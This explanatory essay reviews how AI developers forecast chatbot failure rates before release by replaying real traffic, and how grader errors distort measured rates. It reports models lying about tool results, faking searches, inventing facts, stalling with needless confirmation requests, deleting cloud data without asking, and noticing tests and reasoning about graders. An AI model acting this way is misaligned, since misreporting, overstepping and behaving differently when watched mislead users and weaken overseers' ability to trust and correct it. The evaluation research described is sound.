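An error of 10 cases per 100,000 replies is trivial for a failure that occurs 250 times per 100,000 but serious for one that occurs five times. Williams and colleagues therefore use the *multiplicative error*, the larger of forecast and outcome divided by the smaller. If the true rate is 10, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have an error of 1.5. Because the ratio is undefined when a count is zero, they add half a case to every count and one to every sample size before dividing.

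OpenAI made 60 forecasts across the three models. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its summary for general readers, gives a median error of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times as large. On a logarithmic scale, the forecasts and the production rates had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the failures are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome. Using GPT-5.2's production rates as the forecast gives about 0.87, and the median error is about 1.5 for both forecasts.

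A developer deciding whether to release a model mostly wants to know what will get worse. OpenAI already had a test for this, Challenging Prompts, which uses real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Error rates on these prompts can show whether a new model does better or worse than the last one, though OpenAI warned in its system card for GPT-5.4, the safety document that accompanies a release, that they do not represent average traffic. Nine of the restricted-content categories have such a test, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

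The replay was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2, which rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies when the replay had predicted a fall. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties, because no model ever failed on its extremism prompts. Without extremism, the replay was right in nine of ten comparisons and Challenging Prompts in seven. The comparison also selects categories by how much they turned out to change, which nobody knows before release. Over all 27 comparisons, the replay was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. The replay still looks better, and it needs no special set of prompts for each failure, but its lead is much smaller than 12 against seven suggests.

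### Why assuming no change did as well

Williams and colleagues had named a different comparison as their main test. They asked whether the replay would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its mean score was slightly worse.

The table shows seven of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Lying about tools" means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. "Confirmation hacking" means asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task, and "fabricated facts" means stating something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates it is false.

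| Failure mode | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
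| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Many rates hardly changed between the two models, and in those cases the old rate is a hard forecast to beat. The replay was closer than the old rate in only three of the nine categories that changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but in eight of the 11 that changed more.

The replay also had a fairly constant bias in some categories, which does the most harm where the true rate changes little. For harassment, the production rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were 70.4, 56.0 and 63.4, while the forecasts were 38.6, 29.2 and 36.5, a little over half the true rate each time. A bias like this mostly cancels when two simulated rates are compared. The simulated rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of about 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's production rate of 56.0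 gives 54.4, which is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the raw forecast was, but it still predicts a fall when the rate rose.

The result also depends on the scoring rule. The researchers' formal tests used the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the observed count would be if the forecast were correct. This rule gives the most weight to common failures that a forecast gets badly wrong. The replay's poor forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking worsened its score more than its good forecast for lying about tools improved it. Without the fabricated-facts category, the replay would have had the better average score. The result is weak evidence in either direction because removing one of the 20 categories reverses it.

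The argument for using the replay depends on results like the one for lying about tools. A developer who assumed no change would have expected 65 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 207. The replay gave a forecast of 198 using conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2, so a change in what users asked could not have caused most of the rise.

### Registered forecasts and later revisions

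Researchers who have seen the results can easily adjust a forecast to fit them, even unintentionally. They guard against this by *preregistering* their work, or filing their predictions and methods publicly before they see the results. Williams and colleagues filed forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they filed new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until 21 April.

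They then found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the replay. An error in their code had made the Challenging Prompts estimates worse, and they had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. The table shows how the replay's advantage varied between versions. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the replay were no better than its rival.

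| Forecasts | Closer than assuming no change | p | Closer than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, results unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made before release show no statistically significant advantage over either rival. Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 does not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. In its summary, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered but does not mention that the team revised them after release. The rival estimates were also crude. To convert Challenging Prompts scores into production rates, the researchers fitted a two-parameter line to three earlier models in each category.

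OpenAI designed the method, ran it on its own models and private data, and graded the results with another of its models, so no outsider can repeat the study. The researchers published their misses and corrected mistakes that had made their results look better, but the next forecasts have proved hard to check. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast failure rates for GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.4 traffic and called the method "still experimental". In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the simulation had since changed too much for a fair comparison between those forecasts and GPT-5.5's real rates.

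In the April card, OpenAI forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. In the July card, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family. But when OpenAI ran both models through the new simulation for the July card, it found no significant difference between them on harassment, so most of the drop must come from the change in how OpenAI measured it.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

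The largest miss concerned *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. This failure first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated search on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and concluded that this method would have exposed the behaviour before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common failure.

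For GPT-5.4, OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so OpenAI predicted a sharp fall, but the rate more than tripled. Chance variation in the sample can't explain this. If the replay used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the forecast corresponds to about three cases, while the true rate would have produced about 70.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations. This separates two possible causes:

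forecast / production rate = (replay on old conversations / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / production rate).

The first ratio on the right isolates the effect of changed inputs, because it compares the same model in the same test environment on two sets of conversations. The second isolates the effect of the environment's lack of realism by comparing the same model on the same conversations inside and outside the test environment. The two effects can partly cancel if they act in opposite directions.

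Most of the large errors came from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so changed inputs can explain a factor of at most 2.5, and the environment accounts for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the tests ran the model on a different version of the software than production used, and they have since replaced it. OpenAI regards this as good news, because engineers can improve a test environment more easily than they can predict how users will change.

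The July system card repeated the check with GPT-5.5 on its own traffic. The median error from the environment was 1.2 for restricted content and 1.5 for misleading behaviour, where several errors were too large to be due to chance. There was no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is encouraging, but there was almost none in the simulation of GPT-5.4 either.

The researchers also looked for new kinds of failure in GPT-5.4's real traffic and found none. They had calculated in advance what such a result could rule out, assuming that their search would notice any new failure that appeared at least ten times in the sample. A failure with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the probability of it appearing fewer than ten times is only 0.5%. With up to ten new kinds of failure at or above that rate, the chance of missing any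 of them is at most 5%, provided the search is as reliable as they assumed. OpenAI puts the practical limit for the forecasts themselves at about one case in 200,000 messages, and rarer failures need other methods.

### Rates that move between and within releases

The production rates that Williams and colleagues collected to check their forecasts are informative in their own right. Few outsiders ever see how often a widely used chatbot produces each kind of bad reply, let alone how the figures change from one version to the next. These are cases per 100,000 replies:

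| Failure mode | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Newer models were better on some failures and worse on others. The rate of hateful content more than tripled, then halved, then doubled. Non-violent wrongdoing fell at every step. ("Wrongdoing" means helping with requests about illegal or violent conduct.) Sexual content fell once and then rose twice. A deployer who measured hateful content under GPT-5.2 and used that figure for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of two.

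Rates also changed while the model's name stayed the same. Williams and colleagues calculated weekly rates within each deployment and compared their variation with the changes from one model to the next. They left out weeks with little data and excluded GPT-5.4, for which they had only two weeks. In the median category, the rate varied more within a deployment than between adjacent ones, but the reverse was true in the quarter of categories with the most variation.

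The researchers admit that this comparison is confounded. OpenAI changes the system prompt and makes other adjustments during a deployment, so a swing in the weekly rate may reflect a change in the product rather than in what users asked. Chance probably also adds to the swings. GPT-5's 200,000 conversations cover about 14 weeks. If the weekly rates come from that sample, each week has around 14,600 conversations. At GPT-5's average rate, only one or two of those would contain hate, so one extra case could nearly double that week's rate.

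The researchers sampled conversations from each model's whole period of use, and they now think recent traffic might have been better. Replaying only the newest conversations would help if the weekly swings came from drift in users' questions, but much less if they came from edits to the system prompt, because the new model writes its reply under its own system prompt.

### Whether the model notices the test

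Models can often tell a test from real use, and if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its measured failure rate will be misleadingly low. Suppose a model fails on 1% of inputs when it suspects nothing and never fails when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test on 5% of the test inputs, the measured rate is 0.95%, which is close to 1%. If it suspects a test on 99% of them, the measured rate is 0.01%. OpenAI has written on its alignment blog that awareness of evaluation has already influenced the results of some tests of models' behaviour.

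Real conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones do. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2, using three measures. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the chain of thought for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

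| Inputs | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| AIME mathematics problems | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Replayed traffic looks almost the same as real traffic, while every ordinary test looks very different. The first measure alone would exaggerate the problem, because the copy that judged the transcripts relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, and almost any model can recognise a competition problem without behaving differently. The other two measures are more closely related to behaviour. A monitoring model also rated how much metagaming had affected each decision, from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 50.5 in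 the tests for scheming, 72.7 in the tests for cheating, and 0.08 in real traffic. The monitor based these ratings on the model's reasoning, not on an experiment that removed the model's suspicion of being tested and checked whether its behaviour changed.

In real use, the model may suspect a test when users quiz ChatGPT to see what it can do or paste in homework. Such conversations are part of the production rate, so a good simulation should reproduce them in the same proportion rather than eliminate suspicion altogether. In the comments on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a reader asked whether the conversations that arouse suspicion are also the ones most relevant to safety. If they are, suspicion could have a large effect on one failure mode even if it arises in only a small share of conversations. Someone replied that tool errors and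 other surprises tend to trigger suspicion, and suggested that this is why it is rarer in the simulation than in real use.

Newer models more often notice that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a replay of internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mixture of models, so it isn't an exact baseline, but by this measure the replays were no longer nearly indistinguishable from real use. OpenAI checked whether this awareness could explain why Astra misbehaved less than Sol. Astra had 53% fewer serious failures across all tasks and about 57% fewer among tasks where neither model mentioned a test, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from the cases where Astra mentioned one. This check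 would miss any awareness that a model leaves out of its written reasoning.

Purpose-built tests do even worse. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Given this awareness and the few days it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how well aligned the model is.

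### Replaying the work of coding agents

Researchers can replay a chat from its text alone, but a coding agent's next step may depend on the files in a repository, the state of a server and the results of hundreds of earlier commands. Reconstructing all of that is often impossible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools. When the agent issued a command, this *tool simulator* wrote a plausible response. They tried it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. The session record is especially useful because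 it helps the simulator reproduce unexpected tool failures, such as a dropped connection, which often lead agents to misbehave.

To test realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time with a bare simulator and 49.5% of the time with all the aids; guessing would give 50%. The researchers had tuned the simulator over eight rounds against this kind of judge, which probably helped. In the later system cards, with newer models as agents and judges, the figure was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

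Fooling a judge is only indirect evidence that the failure rates are right. Replaying a model on its own sessions is a more direct check. When the researchers did this with GPT-5.4, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The simulation also predicted that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored how staff used the model.

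For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks and flagged 34 serious cases (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Wilson intervals, 0.045–0.088% for Astra and 0.107–0.169% for Sol, don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The rates apply to OpenAI's engineers, and the company cautions against treating them as estimates for outside customers.

### WildChat, a substitute for outsiders

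Deployment simulation needs real conversations, which outside testers lack. The best-known public collection is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). It contains a million conversations from people who agreed to have them published anonymously in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The conversations are now old, dating from April 2023 to May 2024, when the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations, and compared the failure rates with those in production. The mean multiplicative error was 2.44, against 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT traffic. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, and were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but not good enough to settle a close comparison.

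In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and examined the errors more closely. The predicted rates had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at about the real rate, even though the models in the original conversations had never done it. An outsider could therefore have found this new failure using only public data.

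WildChat was much less useful for failures connected with tools and longer tasks. For the six categories of this kind, which include fabricated facts and lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, unless a few extreme cases dominate it. Larger errors for these six are unsurprising, though, because about two thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

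Outsiders also can't read the models' private chains of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid these from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, about threefold, because a grader that sees only a confident answer can't detect doubts expressed in the chain of thought.

These error figures come from OpenAI's models, and WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so WildChat may predict other companies' failure rates less well. Only those companies could check this, by comparing WildChat replays with their own traffic. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, but they had no production data from the other companies to compare with. They also warn that the judge may have favoured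 OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead gave almost the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

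## What counts as a failure, and how grader errors distort the count

Changing the definition of a failure can alter a comparison between models much more than changing the judge did for Sheahan and Carroll. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared models on 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature zero, giving 9,000 answers per model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labelled each answer as safe, harmful, gibberish, or lacking a clear refusal where the request called for one.

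The table compares Google's Gemma 3N E4B with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B under three definitions of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.25 |
| Harmful answers and missing refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.37 |
| Harmful answers, missing refusals and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.49 |

All three rows describe the same answers. Gemma failed to refuse clearly in 14.1% of its answers, compared with 0.5% for GPT-OSS, but it produced essentially no gibberish, compared with 6.1% for GPT-OSS. A deployer has to choose the definition of failure that matches the harm they are concerned about. For example, a person who gets gibberish can ask again, but a program that passes the answer on to another program may break.

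The figures also depend heavily on one rule in the grader's instructions. If a request had a harmful purpose, any answer without an explicit refusal counted as a failure, even if it was safe and steered the user elsewhere. Some people would call such an answer good. Broadwater checked 100 randomly chosen labels by hand and recommends a separate audit of these borderline cases.

The ratios are not precise to two decimal places, because 90 prompts are a small sample no matter how many times each one runs. A single prompt that failed every time would be enough to produce a rate close to GPT-OSS's 1.3%.

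Broadwater also ran a conventional test with three answers per prompt, in which the models scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. Broadwater argues that so few repeats hide failures. But the number of repeats shouldn't change the average score, and scoring the 9,000 labels on the same scale gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Those gaps are too large to be chance, so the two tests probably graded answers differently.

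### Missed failures and false alarms

A grader makes mistakes even when the definition of failure is precise. Testers often report how frequently it agrees with people, but this is a poor measure of how well it grades when failures are rare. If 1% of answers are failures, a grader that never flags anything agrees with people 99% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 models as graders and reports that, for all of them, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance.

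Two separate numbers are more useful. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of true failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good answers that it does not flag. The false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity.

Write R for the true failure rate, Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and F for the share of answers that the grader flags. The flags consist of the failures it catches and the good answers it wrongly flags:

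F = R · Se + (1 − R) · (1 − Sp).

Collecting the terms in R gives F = R · (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and solving for R gives

R = (F + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models. They treat a correct answer as the positive outcome, so what they call sensitivity is specificity here. The correction requires Se + Sp to be greater than 1, which means the grader must flag a larger share of failures than of good answers.

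Suppose the online shop's grader flags 2% of answers and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The true rate is then 0.01/0.89, or about 1.1%. In 10,000 answers, about 112 are failures, and the grader catches 101 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,888 good answers, so about half of its 200 flags are false alarms. With a specificity of 98%, false alarms would account for all 200 flags, and the formula gives a true rate of zero. With 97%, it gives about −1.1%, which is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

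False alarms distort the count more than missed failures do because good answers far outnumber failures. An error of one percentage point in the specificity moves the estimate by (1 − R)/(Se + Sp − 1) points, and the same error in the sensitivity moves it by R/(Se + Sp − 1). At a true rate of 1.1%, the error in specificity moves the estimate almost 90 times as far. OpenAI's grader found a few cases of self-harm per 100,000 replies. At that rate, one false alarm in every 50,000 good replies would produce about half the count.

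With the shop's grader, the uncorrected share overstates the true failure rate when that rate is below about 9%, because false alarms then outnumber missed failures, and understates it when the rate is higher.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports how accurately GPT-5.4, a recent grader, judged whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (96.8% specificity). This accuracy is good enough for measuring a common outcome. But if a grader with the same error rates checked for a failure that occurs in 0.7% of answers, it would flag about 3.8% of answers, and five in six flags would be false alarms.

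### Uncertainty about the grader

People estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of hand-labelled answers, so both figures have sampling error of their own. If the grader marks n answers, and people have labelled m₀ good answers and m₁ failures to test it, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ F(1 − F)/n + (1 − R)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + R² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

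Suppose the shop's grader marked 10,000 answers, and its 99% specificity was estimated from three false alarms on 300 good answers and its 90% sensitivity from ten misses on 100 failures. The specificity term makes up 94% of the variance in the estimated failure rate. If the shop treated the grader's error rates as exact, its interval would run from 0.8% to 1.4%. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which includes the grader's uncertainty and adjusts for small samples, runs from zero to about 2.3%. The shop could narrow this interval by having people check more good answers, whereas running the grader on another 100,000 answers would barely change it.

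Epidemiologists argued over the same problem in 2020. In a survey in Santa Clara County, California, 1.5% of people tested positive for Covid-19 antibodies, on a test with an estimated false-positive rate of 0.5% (*Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test*, 2020). *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) lists the competing estimates of prevalence. The survey team's revised interval was 0.7% to 1.8%, other statisticians put it at 0.3% to 2.1%, and a third analysis could not exclude zero. The analyses used the same survey data but treated uncertainty about the test differently.

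### Prediction-powered inference

If people have to label answers anyway, the shop could skip the grader and estimate the failure rate from the human labels alone. This is often better than using the correction formula. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers is better. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat using the same number of human labels directly, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Graders need to be even more accurate when failures are rare. By their criterion, a grader with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity helps only if the failure rate is above about 1%.

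*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same labels more efficiently. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the machine's result on a large sample and subtract the average error that it makes on a smaller sample with human labels. For a failure rate, this means

estimate = flagged share of the large sample − (flagged share − human failure share) in the small sample.

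Suppose the grader flags 200 of 10,000 answers, or 2.0%. People also label a separate random sample of 1,000 answers and find 12 failures. The grader flags 23 of those 1,000, including 11 of the failures and 12 good answers. It therefore overcounts by 11 in 1,000, or 1.1 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 2.0 − 1.1 = 0.9%.

This turns out to be slightly less precise than ignoring the grader, because the grader and the people disagree on 13 answers, more than the number of failures. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ, which the method chooses from the data:

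estimate = human failure share + λ · (flagged share of the large sample − flagged share of the small sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. For the shop, the best value is about 0.43.

| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human labels alone | 1.20% | ±0.67 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.90% | ±0.76 points |
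| PPI++ | 1.07% | ±0.53 points |

(These margins use the bell-curve approximation, which is rough with only 12 failures.)

PPI++ is as precise here as about 1,650 human labels would be alone. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) found in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that methods of this kind can't cut the number of human labels by more than half if the grader is no more accurate at the task than the model it grades.

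In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the correction formula in large samples. They also showed that PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance possible without further assumptions about the grader.

The method is valid even if the grader is poor, but the human-labelled answers must be a random sample from the same population as the rest. Suppose the shop instead reuses an old test set in which half the answers are failures. The grader flags 45.5% of that set, which is 4.5 points too low, so the method wrongly adds 4.5 points to the shop's 2.0% and gives 6.5%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 1.1%, because it requires only that the grader's sensitivity and specificity be the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

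### Constrained maximum likelihood

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate together. *Maximum likelihood* means choosing the values that would make the observed counts most probable. With a = 1 − Sp for the false-alarm rate, an answer that people have labelled falls into one of four groups:

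- failure, flagged: R · Se
- failure, missed: R · (1 − Se)
- good answer, flagged: (1 − R) · a
- good answer, left alone: (1 − R) · (1 − a)

For an answer without a human label, only the total probability of a flag, R · Se + (1 − R) · a, matters. A computer searches for the values of R, Se and a that best fit both sets of counts.

With few human labels, this search can settle on implausible error rates for the grader, so Shen and colleagues restrict the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate to ranges. An earlier workshop version of the method used bounds the tester already knew. The current version computes them from the human labels as 75% credible intervals (Bayesian ranges with a 75% probability of containing the true value). For the shop's 1,000 labelled answers, the sensitivity would have to be between about 75% and 95%, and the false-alarm rate between about 0.9% and 1.7%.

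The restriction reduces variance but can introduce bias, because a 75% interval has a one-in-four chance of excluding the true value and pulling the estimate towards the wrong answer. Shen and colleagues calculate the size of this bias for the simpler case in which the tester fixes each error rate at a single value. If that value is wrong, collecting more data does not remove the bias, and when failures are rare, a wrong false-alarm rate causes most of it. They do not analyse the bias for ranges computed from the same labels that the search then reuses.

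In experiments, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Because this error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, that reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more human labels. A version that groups answers by the grader's confidence and estimates each group separately cut the error by up to about 30%, equivalent to about 40% more labels. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

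The method assumes that both samples are random draws from one model's outputs and that the human labels are correct. The basic version also assumes that the grader has the same error rates for every kind of answer. The method is a reasonable choice for a team that has a hundred labels and can tolerate a small bias. For a rare failure, PPI++ is safer, because the shop can't easily tell whether its allowed range for false alarms contains the true value.

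### Measuring prohibited content on Pinterest

Social media companies have been estimating the rates of rare events for years. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Pinterest uses to estimate what share of each day's views go to content that breaks a given policy. The system has run daily for more than a year.

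A simple random sample would contain few violations. The system instead gives each item a chance of selection that rises with its number of views and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A small constant keeps items with scores near zero from dropping out entirely. A language model then labels the selected items using the written policy. Finally, the system divides each item's contribution by p, its probability of selection:

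estimated share = Σ (views × label / p) / Σ (views / p), where the label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

An item that was ten times as likely to enter the sample therefore counts a tenth as much. The risk score affects only which items the language model is given, so a poor score widens the interval without biasing the estimate. The scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone, depending on the policy.

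Unequal sampling doesn't reduce the harm from false alarms. Suppose the shop draws 1,000 answers about refunds, which make up 5% of its traffic, and 1,000 about everything else. Each answer from the second group counts 19 times as much as one from the first. A grader with 99% specificity wrongly flags about ten answers in the second group, and after reweighting these add 0.95 percentage points to a failure rate of about 0.7%.

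Dobi and colleagues offer the Rogan–Gladen correction as an option, but Pinterest prefers to report the uncorrected figure and monitor the labeller's error rates separately. This keeps the metric simple and works tolerably for tracking trends, but it makes changes look smaller. With the shop's grader, if the true rate doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%, the flagged share would rise only from 2.0% to about 3.0%. Pinterest keeps its absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much false alarms contribute to them.

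Most of this procedure would work for a chatbot's logs. The shop could use a fast classifier to find answers that mention refunds or time limits, send more of those to the grader, and reweight the results. Each answer usually has one reader, so the shop doesn't need to account for the number of views. A bigger difference is that a new model's answers, unlike the pictures, don't exist until the model writes them, so before release the shop can score only the customers' messages unless it generates all the answers first.

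Even with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy, Pinterest's measurements varied from day to day. In many areas, shifts in topic and inconsistent labelling of borderline cases caused more of this variation than sampling error did. The company sends a random portion of each day's items to human reviewers and regularly retests the labeller on examples that policy experts have marked.

### Checking the grader again for each model

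A grader's error rates depend on the answers it grades. If a new model writes longer answers with more numbers in them, a program that looks for invented refund rules will flag more answers that contain none. Suppose the true failure rate stays at 1.1% but the grader's specificity falls from 99% to 98% on the new answers. The extra false alarms raise the flagged share from 2% to 3%. If the shop still uses the old specificity, it will calculate a true rate of 2.2% and wrongly conclude that failures have doubled.

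Sensitivity can change too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a grader may overlook errors that its own family of models tends to make. Switching from another company's model to one related to the grader could then look like an improvement.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how badly grader errors can distort a comparison between models. Mistral Large graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known correct answers. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one no better than chance, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that false gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of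 19 to 49.

When Fiedler used separate human labels for each model, PPI++ got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead, putting it at about 15 points. The grader was very poor at this task, and a better one would distort the comparison less. On mathematics questions, the grader did better and its error rates for the two models were not clearly different, but the shared correction still produced a 9-point gap between models that were practically equal. Fiedler advises testers to publish the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and to weaken their claims if these differ between models.

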